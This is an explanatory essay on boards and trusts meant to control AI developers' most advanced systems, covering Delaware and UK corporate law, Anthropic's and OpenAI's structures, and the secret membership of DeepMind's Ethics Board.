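# Boards meant to control an AI developer's most advanced systems: design, secret membership and accountability

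## What does it mean for a board to control a developer's future AI?

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and some of them have set up, or tried to set up, a separate body to keep those systems in check. These oversight bodies go by various names, including ethics board, safety committee, expert panel and trust. Their founders expected much of the work to concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a future form of AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can. AGI has no settled definition, which matters to lawyers as well as researchers because companies have written the term into contracts. The best-known oversight body is the Ethics Board at DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014. Neither company ever officially named the board's members.

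### Five people and an email

An email of 24 June 2015 contains a very simple version of the idea. Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk about a new laboratory, the future OpenAI, which would try to create the first general AI. He proposed five people to govern it: Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and himself. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Where it wasn't obvious what that required, "the 5 of us would decide". Musk replied that night, "Agree on all". The full wording is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which compiles emails made public in Musk's lawsuit against Altman and in OpenAI's blog posts.

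In a few lines of email, Altman proposed giving five people the final say over a technology that nobody had built. He did not explain how the five would replace a member, whether a three-to-two vote would be enough to decide, or who could ask them for their reasons. These gaps are forgivable in an early proposal, but anyone designing such a board has to fill them.

By November the plan had changed. In an email that OpenAI (2024) later published, Altman described a nonprofit whose board would start with himself, Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever, who would then elect two outsiders. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released "any technology that potentially compromises the safety of humanity". This power to block a release was much narrower than the power in the June plan, under which five people would decide how to use the technology.

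### Company boards and the bodies around them

Anthropic and OpenAI are both registered in Delaware, like most large American companies, so Delaware law governs their boards. Under section 141 of the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, a board of directors manages the company's business or directs those who do. In practice, the board picks the chief executive, oversees their work and approves the largest decisions. Directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders, according to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*. Stockholders elect the directors and can remove or sue them. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* concludes that the main mechanisms of corporate law all push a board towards the financial interests of investors.

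A board can delegate nearly all of its powers to a committee, but under the same section only directors may sit on one, so a panel of outside ethicists is not a board committee in the ordinary sense. Delaware does allow a company's founding charter, the certificate of incorporation, to give the board's powers to other people. Without such a provision, outsiders need some other legal basis, and developers have tried several.

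The weakest arrangement is an advisory panel. OpenAI announced one in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), which names the members and includes the sentence "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". In January 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, the council unanimously opposed a planned erotic mode for ChatGPT, and OpenAI told its members that it intended to go ahead anyway. In March the company postponed the launch indefinitely, citing other products, internal concerns and technical trouble, but said the feature was still coming. The council's advice may have contributed to the delay, but OpenAI had no obligation to follow it.

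A panel created by contract can have real power, but only as long as the parties want it. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration by the company that it had reached AGI. The panel's finding would affect Microsoft's rights under their partnership. Six months later the two companies signed new terms that did not include a panel, according to TechYes' *Openai microsoft renegotiate contract* (2026).

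A trust can also hold power over a developer by appointing its directors. Delaware law lets a company's charter give one class of stock the right to elect particular directors. Only holders of that class can then remove those directors without cause. Anthropic used this rule to create its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, with the power to elect and remove a majority of the board.

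OpenAI has a nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, with its own board and charitable mission. The Foundation has special voting rights to appoint every director of the for-profit company and replace them at any time, as OpenAI's *Our structure* sets out.

Both for-profit companies are also public benefit corporations. This is a type of company, not an oversight body, though people sometimes talk as if it did the same job. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter. The public cannot enforce this requirement. Directors owe no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit, and only stockholders with at least 2% of the shares (or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that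 is less) can sue over the balance.

Delaware's Court of Chancery issued its first decision on the duties of public benefit corporation directors on 29 July 2026, in a dispute over a financing that would raise two investors' combined stake in a company from about 25% to nearly 85%. The judge dismissed the claims under a statutory safe harbour for decisions that are informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, read the ruling as giving these boards significant protection and flexibility. (Simmerman was among the lawyers who helped to design Anthropic's trust.) The public benefit form therefore permits directors to put safety ahead of profit but does very little to make them do so.

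### Four control rights

A board's "control" over an AI is a vague idea, so it helps to divide it into specific legal powers, or control rights. The four that matter most are appointing directors, vetoing a release, owning or licensing the technology, and obtaining information. A board can easily have some of these powers without the others.

Anthropic's trust can appoint directors but cannot dismiss the chief executive. A company spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023 that this would remain so even once the trust's powers had fully phased in (*After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*), and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* found the same arrangement in the company's 2026 share prospectus. If the trustees disliked a planned launch, they would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them and hope that the new ones acted in time.

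A body with a veto can stop a product quickly, but the veto alone doesn't let it choose who runs the company or what they build next. For example, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, part of the Foundation's board, can require safety measures up to and including halting a release. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that Delaware's attorney general secured that commitment when the company restructured.

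A company can hold rights to a developer's technology without having any say in its governance. Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI and has a licence to its models and products through 2032, which became non-exclusive under terms Microsoft (2026) announced in April. But Microsoft cannot choose any of OpenAI's directors, because only the nonprofit's board can appoint them under the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025). Altman's 2015 foundation would have been in a much stronger position, since it would have owned the technology outright and its governors would have decided what to do with it.

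Microsoft also offers the clearest example of information without power. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and then took him back, Microsoft obtained an observer's seat on the board, which it gave up in July 2024. TechCentral reported that the observer could attend board meetings and see confidential material but had no vote, including on the choice of directors. The other three rights depend on information, because a committee can't veto a release that it hasn't heard about. The Class T stock accordingly entitles Anthropic's trust to notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company.

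Power also depends on more than legal rights. According to Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024), Microsoft played a key part behind the scenes in bringing Altman back before it had any seat in the boardroom.

### Four things to keep secret

An oversight body can be secret in different ways. Outsiders may not know that it exists, who is on it, what it discusses, or what it decides.

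Altman's email shows how one of these can be public while another stays secret. One published copy, in Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*, has three of the five names blacked out. Readers can learn that a governing group was proposed, how large it would be and what it would control, but not who most of its members would be. Similarly, the public knew that the DeepMind board existed but not who was on it. The names of the members of OpenAI's well-being council were public from the first day, but their argument with the company in January 2026 came out through a newspaper.

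Private discussion is normal. Delaware companies must have an officer who records the proceedings of directors' meetings, but the record goes into the company's own book, and there is a decent case for letting directors speak without an audience. Hidden membership is harder to defend, because outsiders can't check whether a member has a financial interest, relevant knowledge or a close friendship with the chief executive. Hidden decisions are even worse, because if a committee with a veto never announces anything, outsiders can't tell whether it examined ten models and approved them all or never met.

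### Accountability

Publishing more would help, but it would not by itself make a body accountable. In the standard account, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

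Each part of this definition excludes something that often passes for accountability. If a company publishes a safety report but no particular forum has to examine it, Bovens would call that transparency. Consulting experts before a decision doesn't count either, since accountability concerns what the actor has already done. Bovens also requires that the actor could face consequences, because that possibility separates being held to account from volunteering information. The consequences need not be legal penalties, and can include a forced resignation, a veto or a reputation ruined on television. The forum doesn't have to impose them itself. An ombudsman who can only publish findings may still get results if a parliament acts on them.

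Bovens's definition concerns a relationship rather than a type of institution, so it applies to a private company's board even though the board, unlike the European Union officials he was writing about, does not exercise public authority. Applying it is complicated because an oversight body is in two such relationships at once. OpenAI's safety committee is a forum when it questions staff about a new model. It is also an actor, so someone must be in a position to ask it why it allowed the model's release.

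An ordinary board answers to stockholders, who can question directors, vote them out and take them to court. The five people in Altman's email had no one to answer to. Public benefit corporations fall in between. They must report to stockholders at least every two years on how they have promoted their public benefit, but the public sees the report only if the company chooses to publish it or its charter or bylaws require it to.

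### Systems that do not exist yet

A board's control would be easier to define if the systems already existed. An agreement about an existing model can name it. The parties know who has copies and how it performed in tests, and they can bar its release until a certain committee has signed. An agreement about a model ten years away has to describe it instead, and descriptions of future AI often turn out to be wrong. In July 2017 Sutskever, who was as well placed to judge as almost anyone, wrote to Musk that robotics should be completely solved within three years, but it was not. A board whose powers were to begin when robots could do everything would still have had none well after 2020, while language models grew from a curiosity into an industry.

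Drafters can fall back on broad wording, as Altman did in November 2015, but then someone has to decide whether a technology "potentially compromises the safety of humanity". If the laboratory's staff decide, they can keep a system away from the board by concluding that it is safe. If the board decides, it has to see everything, including systems that nobody thought worth mentioning.

Another way is to name a trigger, an event or finding that brings the powers into effect. The parties then argue over whether the event has happened, which is why OpenAI and Microsoft wanted a panel in 2025 to settle the question. Their 2026 contract uses fixed dates instead. The licence runs through 2032, and OpenAI's revenue-share payments continue through 2030 regardless of its technical progress. Dates are easy to verify and can work for a licence, but they would be a poor basis for a safety veto because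 they don't depend on how dangerous the technology has become.

The remaining approach is to choose the people who will judge the system when it arrives, without trying to describe it in advance. Altman's five were a crude version of this. Anthropic's trust is a far more careful one, in which trustees pick directors and the directors make the decisions. This approach avoids having to predict what the system will be like, but a great deal then depends on who the people are and whether anyone can question them.

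The founders of such a board have to guess how well it will work. Anthropic called this one of its hardest design problems, because its trust had to resist attempts to get round it when the stakes were high, yet hardly anyone gets such a structure right the first time. As first described, the trust therefore allowed a large enough supermajority of stockholders to change it and its powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority rose as those powers grew. If enough investors agreed, they could use that clause to repair a faulty trust or to weaken one that was working.

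## What did DeepMind and Google agree about who would control AGI?

Google became DeepMind's only shareholder in January 2014, so any promise it had made about AGI was to a company it now owned. It had no other shareholders to persuade if it wanted to change the arrangement, whereas Anthropic's investors would need a large majority to rewrite its trust. There is good evidence that Google promised an ethics board. But neither company has published the contract that reportedly gave the board its power, and most of what outsiders know about the contract's terms comes from one anonymous person.

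### The sale

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build AGI. Google confirmed on 26 January 2014 that it had bought the company, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind*. The same day, Amir Efrati (2014) reported in The Information's *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board to make sure nobody abused the technology. He cited two people familiar with the deal. The companies hadn't mentioned a board when they announced the sale, so the public learned of it from a leak.

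Later statements support Efrati's report. Asked about the board in January 2016, Hassabis said, "We have convened our ethics board". Later that year, Suleyman said that the Partnership on AI, a new industry group, would complement DeepMind's internal board, not replace it. Both statements are in The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* (2017). Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, told the paper that Google's promise of a "neutral ethics and safety board" was part of the reason DeepMind had turned down a higher offer, though he said he didn't know the details of the negotiations.

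Tallinn may have overestimated how much the board mattered to the decision. Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, identifies Facebook as the higher bidder. *Book review: The Infinity Machine*, posted on the forum LessWrong, says Hassabis rejected Mark Zuckerberg because Zuckerberg couldn't see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing, and chose Google mainly for its computing power. Of the founders, Suleyman pushed hardest for an ethics and safety board. The founders could point to a rival bid during the negotiations, and they never had such a strong bargaining position again.

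None of these people explained what the board could do. Hassabis called it an internal board whose purpose, for the time being, was to educate its own members. That description could fit either an advisory panel or a body with legal powers.

### Hodson's report

Five years after the sale, Hal Hodson reported in *DeepMind and Google* (2019), an article for The Economist's sister magazine 1843, that the two companies had signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the acquisition. Senior barristers in London had drawn it up. Under the agreement, a panel called the Ethics Board would control DeepMind's core AGI technology, "whenever it may be created", and Google could not take over DeepMind's intellectual property unilaterally. All three DeepMind founders reportedly sat on the board.

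Hodson spoke to 25 people, most of them anonymously, but he attributes his account of the contract to only one, "a person familiar with the transaction". The same person judged that the board gave DeepMind "solid legal backing" to keep control of its technology. A second source, close to both companies, told him about the founders' seats. Hodson doesn't say he saw the contract himself.

DeepMind refused to answer Hodson's detailed questions about the agreement, saying only that ethics oversight had been a priority from its earliest days. A company with no such contract could simply have denied it, so the refusal slightly supports Hodson's account, but only slightly, because DeepMind had been refusing to answer questions about the board for years.

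The details are specific, including the contract's title and the profession of the people who drafted it, so a contract of roughly this kind probably existed. Its strength is much less certain. "Solid legal backing" is the opinion of a person familiar with the transaction, who may well have worked on it and been proud of the result.

Later retellings made the claim less precise. 9to5Google's *DeepMind will control any artificial general intelligence it creates, not Alphabet/Google* attributes to DeepMind itself the control that Hodson had attributed to a separate panel. Futurism described a board controlled by Hassabis and his original team, although Hodson's source had said only that the founders were members, not that they held a majority. Retellings in which the contract gave Google control of AGI reverse what Hodson reported. Hodson wrote of "control" without saying which legal powers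 the panel would have, and he did not report that it would own the technology.

If Hodson's account is right, the agreement was mainly a defence against Google. It settled which side of the acquisition would have the final say over AGI and gave at least three seats on the deciding panel to the people trying to build it. That might have stopped Google from rushing a dangerous system into its products, but it would have done much less to guard against a mistake by DeepMind.

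### The meeting at SpaceX

Elon Musk and Hassabis have each told a biographer about their falling-out, and both versions include a meeting at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), an extract from Isaacson's biography of Musk, describes a "safety council" that Google's co-founder Larry Page agreed to create after Google bought DeepMind, with Musk as a member. The council met only once, at SpaceX, and Page, Hassabis, Google's chairman Eric Schmidt, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and a few others attended. Musk left convinced that the council was a sham.

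Musk was an odd choice for the council. He had invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor it, and when he heard that Google was buying the company, he tried to raise money to stop the deal and told Hassabis that Page should not control the future of AI. He and Page also disagreed about whether AI was dangerous. According to Isaacson, Page argued at Musk's 2013 birthday party that machines surpassing people would simply be the next stage of evolution, and accused Musk of bias towards his own species. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk testified in April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, that his worries had crystallised at a 2015 meeting with Page, who predicted that AI would bring utopia. Both men attended the SpaceX meeting, which unsurprisingly reached no conclusion.

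By December Musk had helped found OpenAI, a direct competitor. In a passage that the LessWrong review quotes, Mallaby writes that DeepMind invited Musk and Hoffman in good faith, and that they listened to its plans and then used what they heard to "double-cross" Hassabis.

The biographers also disagree about the date. Mallaby puts the meeting in August 2015. Isaacson gives no date but recounts it before Musk's meeting with President Obama in May of that year. In Isaacson's order, Musk attends, is disappointed, and looks for another way to counter Google. In Mallaby's, Musk had agreed to Altman's June plan for a new laboratory some weeks before the meeting, so he would already have had a conflict of interest when it began. August seems more likely, since Isaacson covers more than a year in a few loose sentences, but each biographer's version is kinder to his own subject.

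### Was it the same board?

The sources don't establish that the group at SpaceX was the Ethics Board in Hodson's report, but there are decent reasons to think it was. Both bodies came out of the same acquisition, and it would be strange for Google to promise two panels on the dangers of AI in one deal. The Guardian also called the promised body an "ethics and safety board", which is close to the title of the contract.

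But Isaacson's council met once, and he mentions no contract and no power over AGI. In January 2016, after OpenAI's launch, Hassabis was still saying that the ethics board was "progressing very well", and Hodson's source described the founders as sitting members in 2019. "Internal" is also an odd word for a group that had included Musk and Hoffman. A year after Hassabis used the word, a DeepMind spokesperson told The Guardian that it was crucial to bring in independent experts from outside AI, and that getting everyone up to speed took a lot of time.

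The SpaceX group may have been a first attempt to fill the board Google had promised, and the founders continued with other people after it broke up. Or it may have been an informal council, and the panel in the contract a separate body with nothing to do until AGI arrived. The first explanation seems a bit more likely, but this is a guess. If the first is right, someone who might have helped control DeepMind's AGI was trying to build his own by the end of 2015.

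### A contract with the only shareholder

Hassabis told his biographer that he had at first wanted a "trustless" way to ensure safety, a remark that a former DeepMind researcher quoted in Transformer in 2026. A trustless arrangement works even if the other side stops being well-meaning. People usually write contracts for that purpose, which can work between two independent companies but work much less well between a company and its owner.

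If Hodson's source was right about everything, and Google put AGI built by DeepMind into its own products without the Ethics Board's consent, DeepMind would be the injured party. Its directors would have to decide whether to sue. DeepMind was a British company, and section 168 of the UK's Companies Act 2006 lets shareholders dismiss a director by a simple majority, whatever the company has agreed with that director. Google was the only shareholder, so it could replace the directors with people who would drop the case. A shareholder can sometimes sue on a company's behalf when its directors won't, but DeepMind had no shareholder other than Google, which would be the defendant.

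Somebody else would therefore need the right to sue. The board itself probably couldn't, because a panel has no legal personality unless someone gives it one, but its members might be able to sue as individuals. If English law governs the contract, which nobody has confirmed, the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets an outsider enforce a term meant to benefit them, provided the parties didn't rule that out. Google may also have made promises directly to the founders when it bought their shares. Senior barristers would surely have noticed that their client was about to belong to the other party, and may have drafted terms to deal with it. The agreement could have been much stronger than its outline suggests, but outsiders can't check.

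Even if the founders had a personal right to sue, they would have had strong reasons not to use it. They worked for the company they would be suing. Hodson estimated that Hassabis's stock from the sale was worth around £100 million, and a source told him that Alphabet, Google's parent company since 2015, had made the founders wait two more years before they could leave with their money. DeepMind also lost £282 million in 2017 and needed its owner's money to keep going.

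DeepMind and Google could change their agreement whenever both consented, unless they had given someone else a say. After the sale, Google could choose the people who would consent on DeepMind's behalf, and neither company had to tell the public about a change. They could have weakened the agreement in 2016 or cancelled it in 2020 without anyone outside finding out.

The parties could have written the board into DeepMind's articles of association, the constitution that every British company must file publicly. Outsiders could then have read the rules and spotted any changes. But the articles wouldn't have bound Google. Section 22 of the Companies Act lets shareholders change even a specially protected article if they all agree, so Google, as the sole shareholder, could have changed it alone.

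Binding an owner like that requires someone else to hold something the owner can't take back. Anthropic's trust holds a class of stock, and Altman's proposed foundation would have held the technology. DeepMind could in theory have issued a special share to an outside trustee, or transferred its AGI patents and code to a separate body before the sale, but Hodson describes Google as the sole shareholder and mentions no such transfer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom told The Guardian that he couldn't think of another case in which a small group had sold itself to a large company and set up a mechanism to oversee how the buyer used its inventions.

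Many of DeepMind's researchers felt more loyalty to Hassabis than to Google, according to Hodson, and Google would rather have them working at DeepMind than at Facebook or Apple. If Google had broken the agreement, Hassabis could have left and taken many of them with him. That threat probably gave him more power over Google than a lawsuit would have. It didn't depend on a contract, although a contract could help by making it obvious when Google had broken the agreement.

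For that to work, the staff have to know what the limit is. DeepMind's health division shows how a public promise helps. Suleyman wrote in 2016 that patient data would never be linked with Google accounts, products or services. In November 2018 Google announced that it was absorbing the division, and the partner hospitals got three days' notice. The promise didn't stop Google, but Hodson could quote it against the company, and DeepMind had to reply that no hospital contract would move without the hospital's consent. Nobody could quote an unpublished agreement about AGI in the same way, so keeping the contract secret made it easier to break, whether or not there were good reasons to hide the members' names.

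### Missing terms

Hodson's report leaves out most of the terms a lawyer would look for first. Nobody has published the size of the Ethics Board, who appointed its members, or whether Google could name any of them. If four people from Google had joined the three founders, the founders would have been in the minority. It also isn't public how many members had to be present for a decision, or what happened if they were evenly split. It isn't clear how "core AGI technology" was defined, or whether the board had any right to see systems that fell short of it.

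The rules for removing members are just as unclear. Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders, later left Google and went on to run AI at Microsoft, one of Google's main competitors. If he had a seat on the Ethics Board, he may have lost it automatically when he left, or the other members may have had to vote him out. Conceivably nobody did anything, because by then the board existed only on paper.

There is also no public evidence that the agreement is still in force. Alphabet, which became Google's parent company in 2015, was not one of the two parties Hodson described, and 9to5Google wrote only that the contract "presumably" applied to the wider group. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, so Google's own researchers might contribute as much to a future AGI as DeepMind's. A clause about "DeepMind's core AGI technology" would then be hard to apply even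 if both sides wanted to honour it.

The processes Google now describes publicly leave most of the authority with the parent company. According to Google (2026), a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases, and an AGI Futures Council, made up of Google's senior managers and members of Alphabet's board, complements the launch reviews. The old contract could survive alongside these if it takes effect only once AGI exists. But the founders spent years seeking more independence from Google after signing it, which suggests they didn't think it was enough. Hassabis told his biographer that he eventually gave up on an arrangement that didn't depend on trust and focused on "creating real trust", so that he could take part in decisions when a safety issue came up.

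## Why keep the members' names secret, and do the reasons hold?

Hassabis could build trust with Google's executives by working alongside them, but the public had to rely on DeepMind's statements about its Ethics Board, which never included a list of members. Reporters and academics kept asking for the names between 2014 and 2017. DeepMind at first said it would publish them, but later stopped saying so.

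### What DeepMind said when asked

Within days of DeepMind's sale to Google, the philosophers Lin and Selinger (2014) asked in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board* what had worried DeepMind so much that it insisted on a board. They also asked whether the deal was related to the seven robotics companies Google had bought the previous December, or whether Google simply wanted a better search engine. They noted that people would naturally gossip when they had so little information. Later that year Hassabis was still setting the board up, according to 9to5Google's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google*, which drew on a profile in MIT Technology Review.

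At a machine-learning event in London in June 2015, Suleyman wouldn't say who was on the board, how Google chose them, how the board would work or what powers it would have (Mizroch, 2015, *Google on Artificial-Intelligence Panic*, Wall Street Journal). "We will make it public in due course," he said. When asked why Google was keeping the membership secret, he replied, "That's what I said to Larry", meaning Larry Page. He added that he completely agreed with the criticism, but "fundamentally we remain a corporation". A Google spokeswoman declined to comment.

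If Mizroch's version is right, one of DeepMind's founders had raised the secrecy with Google's co-founder, without success. A December 2016 article in Nature World News, which drew on Business Insider, has Suleyman giving the same answer when asked what gave Google the right to choose the members without any oversight. In that version he was agreeing about the selection of members, not the secrecy. Mizroch wrote within days of the event, so his account is probably the better one. The later article also reports that Suleyman had said in 2015 that he wanted to publish the names. Neither account gives Page's reply.

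When asked about the board at a January 2016 press conference on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, Hassabis said it had convened and was educating its members. He told The Guardian that nothing major enough to announce had happened yet, but that DeepMind might talk about the board more publicly in future. A few months later, in a passage quoted in the blogger pbokelly's *How Google Plans to Solve Artificial Intelligence* (2016), MIT Technology Review reported that the board consisted of philosophers, lawyers and businesspeople, and that Hassabis expected to disclose their names "shortly". In April 2016 the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies posted a podcast, *Google's DeepMind Ethics Board* (2016), asking in its full title whether the board was a myth.

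When someone asked Suleyman for the names again in late 2016, he instead said that the board would focus on general-purpose learning systems and that the risks it was meant for were decades away. In January 2017 The Guardian reported that it had asked Google and DeepMind for details several times in three years and had received only one on-the-record answer, from the AlphaGo press conference. DeepMind had consistently refused to say who was on the board or what it discussed, and would not confirm whether it had officially met. That last refusal is odd, because Hassabis had said a year earlier that DeepMind had convened the board, which usually means holding a meeting.

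In October 2017 the membership was still secret, according to Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups*. By then Suleyman was describing the board's subject as a problem with a 10-to-30-year outlook. Two years later Hodson reported that the names still weren't public.

Google and DeepMind both named the members of other panels. In 2014 Google had set up a panel on Europe's "right to be forgotten", which lets people ask search engines to remove certain links about them. Google published the members' names and opened the meetings to the public, although its own chairman and chief legal officer led the panel. DeepMind named the members of a separate panel that reviewed its health work, including Richard Horton, the editor of the Lancet. Suleyman said he was proud that they would be unpaid and free to speak publicly. DeepMind Ethics & Society, the new research group that Quartz described,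 was going to publish all its work. The only group that DeepMind kept secret reportedly had legal power over its most important technology.

### Whose reasons are these?

DeepMind gave only a few reasons for the secrecy. Hassabis said the board was internal and discussed confidential matters, that its members were still learning, and that there was nothing major to announce. A year later, a spokesperson said that getting outside experts up to speed took a lot of time. Suleyman's remark about remaining a corporation is more an admission than a reason.

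The best arguments for secrecy are probably that it protects members from lobbyists and lets them speak more freely. Other people have made these arguments, mostly about other committees. Nobody at DeepMind is on record as making them, though the company may have had them in mind. It would be unfair to dismiss secrecy just because DeepMind defended it badly, or to credit the company with arguments it never made.

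Hassabis's point about confidential matters is a good reason to close the meetings. It's a much weaker reason to hide the names, since people can know who sits on a committee without knowing what it discusses.

### Time to learn

In 2014 few ethicists or lawyers knew much about machine learning. A board of outsiders would have needed a long education before it could give a useful opinion on AGI, but reporters might have demanded opinions from the first day. Nick Bostrom made a related point when he told The Guardian that, because the board was meant to deal with long-term issues, it was more important to do it well than quickly.

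Bostrom's argument justifies taking years to choose the members, but not hiding the names of those DeepMind had already chosen. A company can publish the names with a note that the members are still learning and won't comment for a year. DeepMind did something similar with its health panel, whose members were public from early on and were mostly not AI researchers.

Needing time also justifies secrecy only temporarily. It was a fair answer in 2015, but by October 2017 DeepMind had been part of Google for nearly four years. Another difficulty is that the members were apparently learning about AI from the company they were supposed to oversee. If DeepMind had published their names, critics of the company could have written to them with a second opinion.

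### Technical secrets

The best evidence that a board can leak is the meeting at SpaceX. *Book review* recounts that Hassabis believed Musk and Hoffman had used what they heard there against him. A company that expects to build AGI has very good reasons to worry about who hears its plans.

But this didn't depend on the public knowing Musk's name. DeepMind invited a man with a strong interest in competing with it, and keeping the members' names secret did not protect the company from him. It needed to choose different members, have members sign confidentiality agreements, or show them less. Publishing the names might even have helped a little. It wouldn't have revealed Musk's emails with Altman, but reporters could have asked him in December 2015 how he could help oversee one laboratory while founding another.

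A better version of the argument is that secrecy makes it harder for spies and hackers to know whom to target. Members of a board overseeing AGI might keep very valuable information on their personal laptops, and most philosophers are not careful about computer security. But DeepMind's researchers know far more about its systems than any board member would, and they publish papers under their own names. If the company can protect hundreds of these researchers, it can presumably protect a few publicly named board members too.

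### Candour

People may speak more honestly when nobody outside the room will find out what they said. Economists have studied this idea fairly closely, with mixed results.

The best natural experiment comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates in the United States. The Federal Reserve had kept transcripts of the committee's meetings since 1976, but until 1993 the members believed that staff taped over the recordings after using them to write the minutes. Under pressure from Congress, the Federal Reserve agreed to publish the transcripts with a five-year delay.

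Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, used software that sorts the words in a transcript into topics to compare the meetings before and after this change. They looked especially at newer members, who had more of a reputation to build. Once these members knew that outsiders would eventually read their words, they came better prepared to the discussion of the economy, covering more topics and citing more figures. But they also engaged less in the debate over interest rates and kept closer to the subjects that the chairman, Alan Greenspan, had raised. To see which effect mattered more, the economists measured how much each member's remarks influenced what others discussed next. The newer members became more influential, which suggests that the gain from preparation was larger than the loss of debate.

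Theory is also inconclusive. Levy (2007), in *Decision Making in Committees*, modelled a committee whose members want to look competent. Members can show independent judgement by publicly voting against the expected choice, but they get no individual credit for this when votes are secret, so they tend to go along with whatever the voting rule favours. A committee that needs a supermajority to approve a reform will therefore reject more reforms when it votes in secret. Levy also found that, under the right rule, secret voting can produce better decisions than public voting.

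On Levy's model, the effect of secret votes on a board that oversees AI would depend on the voting rule. If a release goes ahead unless four out of five members vote to stop it, secrecy would push the members further towards release. If a release needs four votes in favour, secrecy would push them towards caution. Nobody has published the Ethics Board's voting rule, so outsiders can't tell which way secret votes would have pushed its members.

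*How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* (Fehrler and Hughes, 2018) gives more support to secrecy. Fehrler and Hughes modelled committees whose members each had private information of varying quality, and tested the model in a laboratory. In one version outsiders saw only the committee's decision, in another they also saw how each member voted, and in a third they saw the discussion too. Members who wanted to look well informed pooled their information less well when outsiders could watch, both in discussion and in voting. This effect appeared in the laboratory even though participants shared more than the model had predicted.

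These are decent arguments for closing an oversight body's meetings, and perhaps for keeping individual votes private, but they give very little support for keeping the members' names secret. The public knew who sat on the Federal Reserve's committee both before and after 1993, and the two models also concern members whose reputations depend on what outsiders can see. OpenAI's safety committee, which has named members and private meetings, is much closer to the committees in this research than DeepMind's board was.

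Hiding the names would probably change the members' incentives. Anonymous members can't be embarrassed in public, so they have less reason to conform, but also less reason to read the briefing papers. The company still knows who they are and may decide whether to invite them back. If members care about their reputation and the company is the only audience left, secrecy could make them more eager to please it. This is an extrapolation from the models and would be worth testing.

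### Pressure, and Google's named council

Google took the opposite approach in 2019 and made its members' names public. On 26 March its president of global affairs announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight people, with a short biography of each. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Walker (2019) promised four meetings that year and a published summary of the discussions. The council would advise on difficult cases such as facial recognition, but it had no power to stop anything.

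One member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, quickly resigned. Nearly 2,500 Google employees signed a petition to remove another, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, according to MIT Technology Review. They objected to her views on LGBTQ rights, immigration and the environment. Android Authority estimated that, with members leaving or under attack, Google might have had to replace almost half the council before it met. Google closed the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it. Piper (2019) first reported the closure in Vox, in *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*.

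This is the best example in favor of keeping names secret. If nobody had known who was on the council, it would almost certainly have held its first meeting. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist on the council, was disappointed that it ended (The Register, 2019). She and several others lost the chance to advise Google because of a dispute about someone else, which may well have deterred future candidates.

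The council hadn't made any decisions, though, so the employees weren't trying to influence one. They thought Google had picked the wrong person. Some conservatives would answer that the staff drove out a member who might have disagreed with them, and that anonymity prevents this kind of pressure. Both sides were arguing about who should be allowed to judge Google's AI, and it is hard to see why people outside Google should be excluded from that argument.

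Google also made things worse by not explaining in its announcement how it had chosen the eight members, and by closing the whole council when it could have replaced James or defended her appointment. Closing it was easy because nothing depended on the council. A body with legal powers over a company's technology would be harder to close in nine days. Secrecy might also only have delayed the trouble. Thousands of people at Google cared about the appointment, and the public had learned of DeepMind's own board through a leak. If James's name had leaked a year later, employees would have objected to both her appointment and its concealment.

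Naming the members also let people check their interests straight away. Walker's list included Dyan Gibbens, the chief executive of a start-up working in energy and defence. According to Piper, one of the questions for the council was whether Google should work on military uses of AI. Gibbens may have been an excellent adviser on this because she knew the industry, but readers could see the possible conflict and discount her opinion.

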